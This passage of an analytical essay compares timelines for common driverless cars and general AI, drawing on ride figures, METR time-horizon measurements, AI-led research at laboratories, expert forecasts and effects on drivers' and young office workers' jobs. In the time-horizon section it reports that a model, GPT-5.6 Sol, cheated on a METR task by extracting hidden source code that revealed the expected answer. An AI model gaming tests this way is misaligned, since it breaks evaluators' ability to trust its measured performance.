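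If growth is slower and rides multiply by g each year, a 14-fold increase takes ln(14) / ln(g) years. A g of 2 matches Pichai's description of the year to spring 2026. The California figures give a g of 1.5 for the year to September, and about 1.2 if the growth from April to September continued for a whole year.

Kokotajlo's test allows rides from any company in any country. Waymo's half a million rides a week, Apollo Go's quarter of a million in late 2025 and the smaller fleets suggest a worldwide weekly total of roughly a million in September 2026. This is a guess, partly because the Chinese figures are old, but if it is right, rides need to increase only sevenfold to meet the test.

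| Growth from September 2026 | Waymo alone | All companies, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 22 months | 2028 | 2028 |
| Doubling every year | 2030 | 2029 |
| 50% a year | 2033 | 2031 |
| 20% a year | 2041 | 2037 |

The date depends far more on the assumed growth rate than on whether the count includes China. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because freeway trouble slowed growth that summer and California's figures miss all the new cities outside the state. The first row is probably too optimistic, because Waymo was then growing from a very small base and would now have to add tens of thousands of cars in two years. A date between 2029 and 2033 seems most likely, though a serious crash, or a cheap car that sells well to taxi companies, could move it outside that range.

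### The share of all driving

Waymo's cars drive about 130 million miles a year in California at the third quarter's rate. If its cars elsewhere each drive as far, the national total is around 240 million. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is about 0.008%, or one mile in every 12,500. Driverless trucks barely change that share, since Waymo's fleet now covers Aurora's 250,000 miles in about nine hours. Only about half of Waymo's miles have a passenger aboard.

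Kokotajlo's threshold of a million rides a day is low by this measure. If driverless cars counted as common only once they did a tenth of all American driving, Waymo's mileage would have to grow about 1,250-fold. That would take until 2032 at the pace of 2024 to 2026, until about the end of 2036 if mileage doubled every year, and until 2044 at 50% a year. Growth this fast rarely lasts so long, because each doubling needs twice as many new cars as the one before. Robotaxis would also have to replace many of the trips people now make in their own cars, unless manufacturers started selling driverless cars to the public.

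## Which has come first so far, and what forecasters expect

Waymo has sold driverless rides for years, while nobody yet sells an AI that can serve as a drop-in remote worker. But driverless cars are still rare, so general AI could still arrive before they become common. Progress toward general AI is harder to measure than progress in driverless cars, because a robotaxi company has little to sell until it can remove the driver, while an AI company can earn money for years from a system that only assists people.

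### How long a task AI can finish

The usual measure is METR's time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists how long a task, in a human programmer's time, successive models could complete half the time:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
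| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

On these figures, the horizon doubled about every four months. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was only about four hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

The recent figures are rough. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left few failures from which to judge its limit. In January, METR (2026) reported that 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

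The pace of improvement is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human task completion times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

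Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Some models also cheat. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its measurement of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

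Even an exactly measured horizon would be weak evidence about most jobs. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks are all software development. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that every task is scored automatically, that none involves working with anyone else, and that a single mistake has serious consequences in only a few. METR itself lists these differences from real work.

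In November METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Part of the reason is that developers can automatically reward working code during training, but nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction.

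Naam compares the benchmark with records of real work inside two AI companies. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear assignments and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap arises because METR's human times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark's estimates are three or four times too long. Naam also finds that the real-work horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

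### How much AI research AI does

Kokotajlo thought general AI would most likely arrive after AI had taken over AI research, so the laboratories' own work is a useful early sign. Claude writes over 90% of the code that Anthropic adopts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Leading is one step below full autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, and people still supervise the work and set its direction. Anthropic found no part of its research that Claude ran entirely alone. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the 26% figure needs independent checking.

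OpenAI says that it has built an automated "research intern". By this, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) means a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives a better idea of how often people still have to help. It estimates how many research tasks its agents (programs that work through a task in many steps) finished without human intervention:

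| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents still fell short on more than half of the shorter tasks and almost two thirds of the longer ones. Results also varied by type of work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports 79% success at monitoring training runs, 58% at analysis and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models.

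Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would account for some of the improvement. It also reports that the researchers in charge of the first and largest stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited every main idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

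Waymo's cars appear to need human help less often than these agents do. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped cars that were stopped about four times per 100 rides. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents fail at about 20 of every 100 tasks that take a person 16 minutes. The comparison is loose, since a car that gets help has not necessarily failed.

AI can speed up research without working alone. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If both central estimates are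 right, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's contribution.

This is the best evidence so far for Kokotajlo's route, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites a rival explanation from two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

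AI is widely used outside the laboratories, but often only to a limited extent. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings was unchanged at 37%. Among American firms generally, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August.

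### Where each kind of work stands

The table below shows which dates had passed by December 2026. "Driving" means carrying passengers around a service area more safely than typical human drivers. "Partly reached" means systems pass the test for a good part of the work but not the rest.

| Work | Capability date | Service date | Diffusion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Reached | Reached | Not reached |
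| Programming | Partly reached | Partly reached | Partly reached |
| General remote work | Partly reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| General work, including physical work | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Some taxis now run without a driver, but they cover only about one mile in every 12,500 that Americans drive. AI is used more widely in programming, where it already writes most of the code at some companies, but programmers still have to direct it and check much of its work. If the standard for driving were that a car could go wherever a person can drive, the first two cells for driving would change to "partly reached".

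General remote work is partly reached on capability because a single model can do short tasks from many kinds of office work. No company sells a model that could replace any given remote worker. Jensen Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, so he would presumably mark general remote work as "reached".

AI is further behind at physical work. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. If he is right, a general AI that can also do manual work is at least ten years away, and driverless cars have more time to become common before then.

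Driverless cars entered service before general AI arrived. But by the definition most people argue about, the order is still undecided, because driverless cars are not common and general AI does not clearly exist.

Other narrow abilities came before general AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. All three problems had a clear score or many known answers to learn from. But general language models became good at essay writing and programming, along with much else, before any specialised system did.

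### What forecasters expect

In 2016, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to drive a truck better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2027. Aurora and Kodiak now run driverless trucks on limited routes, but nobody has shown that such trucks can do the job more cheaply across the country.

In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked about general AI in two ways:

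| What machines could do better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task ("high-level machine intelligence") | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation ("full automation of labour") | 2037 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the medians is strange. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

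The way AI Impacts asked its two questions probably affected the answers. Different researchers answered each question. Those asked about occupations began by considering particular jobs, and had to name one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have made full automation seem more distant, though nobody has established that this is the cause. If rewording a question can move the answer by decades, a gap of a few years between a survey date for general AI and a projected date for driverless cars is very weak evidence of which will come first.

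The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts about both narrow and general AI. It counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, and the median among forecasters with strong past records is 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, so the date by which these experts would give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived is later than 2050.

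The panel's median expert in 2025 expected driverless cars to provide about 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. Waymo was then giving roughly 150,000 rides a week, so the whole market must have been about 55 million rides a week. A fifth of that is 11 million a week, or 1.6 million a day, which would pass Kokotajlo's threshold of a million. Waymo's rides would have to slightly more than double every year from September 2026 to get there alone. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks calls very high for a complex technology. The panel's forecast for 2030 therefore looks optimistic, but even if robotaxis took twice as long, they would pass the threshold well before 2050.

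Other forecasts put general AI much sooner. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. To count, the system must pass a long conversation test and several exams, and control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car. Thomas Kwa at METR used a simple model to estimate that 99% of AI research will be automated around 2032. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

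AI Futures, the group Kokotajlo leads, made bolder forecasts in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. According to Naam, the scenario had AI able by now to do software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 to do tasks that take them more than a year. The group has since revised its forecasts. A general AI that arrived near 2027 would arrive before driverless cars were common.

| Forecast | Date | Compared with a million robotaxi rides a day, likely between 2029 and 2033 | Compared with a tenth of American driving, projected between 2032 and 2044 |
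|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 2032 | About the same time | General AI probably first |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2047 | Driving first | Driving first, if growth lasts |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI | 2050 | Driving first | Driving first, if growth lasts |

Forecasters who disagree about the order therefore mostly disagree about when general AI will arrive. Moving that date from 2050 to 2032 changes the order, but most plausible growth rates for robotaxis don't change the first comparison.

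### Why two median dates do not give the odds

A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster whose median is earlier for driverless cars than for general AI may still think general AI has a good chance of arriving first. That chance depends on how uncertain the forecaster is about each date and on whether the two dates are correlated.

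Suppose a forecaster's median is 2033 for common driverless cars and 2040 for general AI. Her uncertainty about each follows a bell curve, with standard deviations of 6 and 12 years. The gap between the two dates then also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 7 years and a standard deviation of

√(6² + 12² − 2 × r × 6 × 12)

where r is the correlation between the dates. Cars come first whenever the gap is above zero. If the dates are independent, r is 0 and the standard deviation is 13.4 years. The mean is then 0.52 standard deviations above zero, which gives cars a 70% chance of coming first. If r is 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 8.0 years and the chance rises to 81%.

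| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that cars come first | Chance that general AI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4 years | 70% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 8.0 years | 81% | 19% |

Both rows have the same medians. The correlation matters because anything that delays or speeds up both technologies changes their dates but has little effect on their order. Some positive correlation is likely, since carmakers are starting to build on general models. But a breakthrough in automated AI research could bring general AI forward by many years and self-driving cars by only a few.

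This example uses a bell curve for convenience, but the curve gives a chance of about one in six that driverless cars were already common by the start of 2027, which is false. Realistic forecasts would rule out dates that have already passed and allow for very long delays. A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking people directly which will come first.

### How past forecasts have turned out

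In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to use driverless ride services in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets and lost several of them that month. The bets all depended on nearly the same event, so the losses together are little more evidence against his judgement than a single loss would be.

In April 2016 he had put the chance at 60%. Looking back, he thought 30% to 40% would have been reasonable, and that 10% would have been about as bad as 60%. Under a standard way of scoring forecasts, he is right about 10% and 60% if the true chance was 35%. The method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so a lower score is better. His 60% scored 0.36 and a forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01, but a single outcome can't show which forecaster had the better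 judgement. If the true chance was 35%, both forecasts were 25 points off, and over many similar events they would do equally badly on average.

His next forecast was much better. In July 2023, his median estimate for when the public would be able to hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest American cities was roughly January 2026. Waymo went from five cities at the start of 2026 to 11 by late April, so his estimate was only a few months early, or slightly more if some of those cities are too small to count. Also in July 2023, he gave about a 30% chance that AI as economically powerful as cheap simulations of human experts would exist by July 2033.

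Brooks made a set of dated predictions in 2018 and has scored them every January since. He thinks they have held up well, though he was a little too optimistic overall. One of his better ones was that the next big development in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, the year he says people accepted large language models as that development. He admits he had no idea what the development would be and was lucky with the year.

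Brooks's most disputed prediction was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo now appears to offer such a service. Brooks created a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements like this, which seem to need no human help but still involve people out of sight. He argues that the companies have not delivered the technology they promised.

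Brooks writes that a self-driving car originally meant one with no driver aboard and no remote driver "offering control inputs". Waymo's cars normally meet that definition, because its remote staff advise them rather than steer them. Even excluding every ride in which staff helped a stopped car, at least 95 of every 100 rides in California would still count, unless many involved requests that Waymo's figures leave out. Brooks has a stronger case on cost and dependence, since cars that stop across a city when staff can't answer are not fully independent of people. But his prediction was about whether the service would exist, and it was probably too pessimistic by several years.

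Musk, by contrast, has predicted advances too early. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla gave its first Austin rides without an employee aboard in January 2026. He was also too early about general AI, saying in 2024 that AI smarter than any human would probably arrive in 2025.

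Some recent forecasts about AI have instead been too cautious. On January 14, 2026, a METR researcher predicted how good AI would become at software engineering that year. A month later, she wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate is well above that, at about 2, though its range extends down to 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

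Correcting for both kinds of error would make forecasts for driverless cars later and forecasts for general AI earlier, so general AI would be more likely to arrive first. The correction should be small, because there are few cases and people tend to remember the most striking misses. Christiano's second forecast was also nearly right without any correction.

Assessments of the *AI 2027* scenario differ depending on the measure used. Thezvi considers the real world several months ahead of the scenario, because METR found that research at Anthropic had already doubled in speed. Naam finds that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, because an AI assistant that often fails can still speed up a team. But a drop-in remote worker has to finish the job alone, so the length of real tasks that AI completes without help is the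 better guide to when such a worker will arrive.

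## What the order means for labour policy

The order of arrival affects whether people who lose their jobs can find other kinds of work. If driverless vehicles become common first, taxi and truck drivers will lose work gradually, and most other occupations will still be open to them. If a general AI that can do remote work arrives first, a bookkeeper who loses her job could not easily become a paralegal, because the same program would do that work too. She would have to look for a physical job at the same time as millions of other people.

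General AI could displace far more workers than narrow AI. If driverless trucks eliminated 294,000 American long-haul jobs evenly over ten years, about 2,450 would go each month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. If AI drop-in remote workers replaced a tenth of America's roughly 160 million workers over five years, about 267,000 jobs would go each month, over a hundred times as many. A tenth is not an extreme assumption, since Karpathy guessed in his interview with Patel that 10% to 20% of the economy is work people could do from home. Help aimed at one occupation could be enough for the truckers, but not for office workers displaced from many occupations.

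### The jobs people expected to go first

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With the help of other experts, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels and used it to estimate the chance of automation for 702 occupations, based on how much each needs dexterity, originality and social skill. The estimates were 89% for taxi drivers, 79% for heavy truck drivers and 4% for developers of application software.

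That ranking now looks almost reversed. AI writes most of the code at some companies, while driverless cars do only a tiny share of American driving. But writing code is only part of a developer's job, and the 47% figure has the same problem because it scores whole occupations. In 2016, three economists working for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked instead at what individual workers did all day and estimated about 9% for the United States.

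The White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* estimated in December 2016 that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs. Heavy-truck drivers held more than half of these jobs. The report counted 80% to 100% of the country's 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers as potentially affected, but only 30% to 40% of school bus drivers, presumably because they also look after children. It recommended training and stronger unemployment insurance.

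Andrew Yang went much further in his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. He often used truck drivers as his example of workers who would soon lose their jobs to automation, and he proposed paying every American adult $1,000 a month. The remedy doesn't fit the example well. Paying about 260 million adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year. Paying 294,000 truckers $50,000 a year for two years would cost $29 billion in total, about 1% of what Yang's plan would cost in a single year. A payment to everyone makes more sense as a response to general AI, which could threaten most people's wages.

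The figure of 294,000 comes from Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who spent six months as a trucker. In a 2018 report, *Driverless?*, he argued that the first driverless trucks would work on motorways between depots at the edges of cities, and that people would still drive the local stretches. So he counted only the long-haul jobs that fitted this pattern. About 83,000 of them were among the best in the industry, and most of the rest had lower pay and high turnover. He expected new local driving jobs to replace many of the lost jobs but feared that they would pay badly.

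Vice President J. D. Vance expects the same shift but does not fear it. In 2025 he predicted that truckers would do more local deliveries, sleep better and earn more. City Journal agreed, in a response to Brad Wilcox, who studies family life and had called AI a "looming threat" to truckers because few other jobs open to working-class men support a family so well. Both sides accept that local work will remain, so their disagreement is about what it will pay. Pay will depend on how many former long-haul drivers compete for the work and on whether companies employ them or treat them as contractors.

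Trucking is also where people go after losing other jobs. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Steve Viscelli describes trainees who had lost factory work or whose knees could no longer cope with building sites. A company might charge them $8,000 for training if it didn't hire them. Viscelli's own pay as a driver started at 25 cents a mile, with a minimum of $500 a week. If driverless trucks remove this fallback, they will also harm future factory and building workers who would have relied on it.

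### Radiology as a warning

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. He was partly right about the software. Karpathy told Patel that computer vision had become extremely good at recognising what radiologists look for, yet the number of radiologists was still growing. Karpathy thought the forecast failed because the job is messy and involves dealing with patients and many other tasks besides reading scans.

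Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015, or roughly 10% after inflation. She also cites a study of three hospitals where radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. If software did all of that reading and demand for scans grew by 56%, hospitals would need about as many radiologists as before (0.64 × 1.56 ≈ 1).

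If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they would now have a severe shortage, because a radiologist needs years of training after medical school. A government that cuts training for a job because AI seems about to take it risks a similar shortage. The case is less relevant to taxi drivers, who spend most of their working time driving, the task that the machine takes over.

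### What robotaxis have done to drivers' pay

A few cities have had robotaxis long enough to give some evidence of their effect on drivers' pay. Most of the American figures come from Gridwise, which collects earnings data from ride-hailing drivers, and they have changed direction. In the year to July 2025, hourly pay fell 6.9% in San Francisco and 5.3% in Austin, according to The Urban Legend (2026). The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* urged caution because only about 100 Waymos were running in Austin.

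By the end of 2025, rideshare drivers in robotaxi cities were completing 5.3% fewer trips an hour than a year earlier, compared with 2.6% fewer nationwide. Hourly pay had fallen 3.7% in Los Angeles, 1.7% in San Francisco and 0.4% in Phoenix, but had risen 1.8% nationwide (The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*).

The newest data look better for drivers. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the spring quarters of 2024 and 2026 and finds that San Francisco's drivers earned 16% more per quarter, although riders paid the same. The companies that run the ride-hailing apps had taken a smaller cut:

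| San Francisco, median ride | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rider pays | $16.95 | $16.95 |
| Company's fee | $3.10 | $1.64 |
| Remainder | $13.85 | $15.31 |

The last row suggests that lower fees alone could have raised a driver's income per ride by about a tenth, though this figure is approximate because it subtracts one median from another. Uber and Lyft may have cut their fees to keep drivers from leaving while Waymo took their customers. If so, the companies have covered the cost of the competition so far, but they have only $1.64 left to give up and can't do so for much longer.

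The pattern across cities doesn't fit that explanation very well. Waymo had about four times as many cars in Los Angeles as in Atlanta in September 2026, but the companies' percentage fee fell by only 3.3% in Los Angeles, compared with 28.7% in Atlanta. Gridwise warns that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each market.

Yu and colleagues estimate that Baidu's robotaxis cut taxi drivers' daily income in Wuhan, China, by 10.9%. They analysed more than 200,000 daily income records using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in income among people affected by an event with the change among similar people who were not. In a survey, drivers also reported longer hours, more stress and a greater wish to find other work.

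The loss is surprisingly large for the size of the fleet. A local transport official counted 400 robotaxis, according to Yicai Global, while Fortune (2024) cites an estimate of 24,000 taxi drivers. Even if each robotaxi did the work of three drivers, the fleet would add only 5% to the supply of taxis. Discounted fares or a concentration of robotaxis in the busiest districts could have made the effect larger. Otherwise, part of the loss probably had another cause.

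Nobody has shown yet that robotaxis have reduced the number of people who drive for a living, but they probably will, judging by how many rides each car gives. The ride-hailing commentator Sergio Avedian told The Urban Legend that each car replaces three or four drivers. This seems high for full-time drivers. An average Waymo gives 19 rides a day, and a person making two trips an hour would need to work about 66 hours a week to match it, which is less than two full-time jobs. At that rate, the 52,500 cars needed for a million rides a day would do the work of about 87,000 full-time drivers.

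Robotaxis also create jobs. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) cites researchers who found that removing the driver splits the work into remote operation, customer support, maintenance and dealing with incidents. But at Waymo's current staffing levels, a fleet of that size would need only about 5,000 remote assistants. It would also need cleaners and mechanics, though cars with human drivers need cleaning and repairs too.

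### Slowing the change or paying for it

American unions have mostly tried to keep a person in self-driving vehicles. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill, sponsored by the Teamsters union, that would have required human safety drivers in heavy driverless trucks for at least five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and said existing regulation was enough, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023).

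The head of the state's union federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in California (Fortune, 2023). That is nearly as many as Viscelli's figure for the whole country, partly because the bill covered every vehicle over 10,000 pounds, including delivery vans, while Viscelli expected people to keep doing local driving. His figure is the better guide for the early years of driverless trucks.

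In 2024, Newsom vetoed a similar bill, which Lockridge (2024) described as effectively a ban on driverless trucks. Nevada considered such a ban in 2025, while a bill in Congress that year, the AMERICA DRIVES Act, proposed allowing trucks with no one aboard to travel between states. In August 2026, the Teamsters sued several California state agencies over the rules for self-driving trucks (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

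Unions got part of what they wanted that September, when Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) lists labour organisations among its supporters, alongside firefighters and other emergency workers. From July 2028, companies must send technicians to incidents, and their remote drivers must work in the United States and hold American licences. Some of Waymo's remote staff now work abroad, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. If the rule covers staff who guide the cars without driving them, it will bring their jobs to America, but robotaxis create only a few thousand such jobs and replace tens of thousands of others.

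A requirement for human drivers protects older workers best. If a career lasts 30 years and the requirement delays automation by five, about a sixth of drivers retire during the delay. A 58-year-old driver may never have to look for other work, while a 28-year-old has to look five years later. The delay also keeps attracting new people to a job that may not last, unless they are warned.

Phased entry is a milder version, in which regulators let the number of driverless vehicles grow by a fixed amount each year. Ride-hailing provides some evidence for it. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to taxi drivers when companies such as Uber arrived. Drivers lost earnings in cities that did not limit the number of taxis, but lost less, or nothing, in more heavily regulated cities. Low earners also became more likely to leave the trade, while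 high earners mostly stayed. The comparison suggests that limits can protect drivers' incomes, although passengers face higher fares or longer waits as a result. Limits on robotaxis might work differently from limits on human-driven taxis.

The alternative is to allow the vehicles and compensate the drivers. One American model is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports. It paid for training and longer unemployment benefits. It also offered workers over 50 wage insurance, which covered half the gap between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. A driver of 55 who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one would get $5,000 a year.

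A similar scheme for drivers would be cheap, and the public could have safer or cheaper transport without drivers alone bearing the cost. But drivers have reason to distrust the offer. The trade scheme never covered workers who lost their jobs to automation alone, and Congress let it lapse for new applicants in July 2022. A law that keeps a person in the cab protects a driver's wage directly, whereas compensation depends on future legislatures continuing to fund it.

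### What has happened to office work

If general AI comes first, the people most exposed are those whose work a language model can do or speed up. The usual measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. It counts a task as exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes without reducing its quality. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that the model could speed up by itself, plus half the share that would also need extra software. The paper estimates that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% had at least half. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, the reverse of what Frey and Osborne had expected.

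We can't tell from exposure whether people will lose work, because a worker who does a task twice as fast may become more valuable. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for job losses in records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into five equal groups by Eloundou's exposure scores.

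They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment in these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by 10% in the other three. The exposed group is therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

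Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022. Employment fell where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them and held steady or rose where they use it to help with their own work. One likely reason firms are hiring fewer young people is that AI is best at the kind of knowledge found in textbooks, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job.

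Other changes could have caused the same pattern. Young staff learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Jobs that people can do from home are often the jobs most exposed to AI. High interest rates may also have hurt some occupations more than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after allowing for other differences:

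| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| How much people work from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

On this evidence, remote work explains only a small part of the gap. But the test compares whole occupations, so it could miss a difference between office-based and remote firms within the same occupation. Fortune (2026) also reports that the pattern remains when Brynjolfsson excludes the technology industry.

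Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Allowing for it halves the gap, and the final estimate of 8 points is too uncertain to rule out zero. Perhaps the market for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also affect graduates because their education taught them to do what AI can now do, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's real effect. A similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree favours the second interpretation.

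AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody yet knows by how much. Employment in jobs exposed to AI and in other jobs was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, says other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in America and Britain since 2022, which is rather early for ChatGPT to be the whole cause.

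If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, laws that protect people from dismissal will miss most of those affected. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that several laws Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, restrict employers' use of AI to fire, overrule or monitor staff. These laws help people who already have jobs. A subsidy for firms that hire and train beginners would suit the present pattern better, though some of the money would go to hiring that would have happened anyway.

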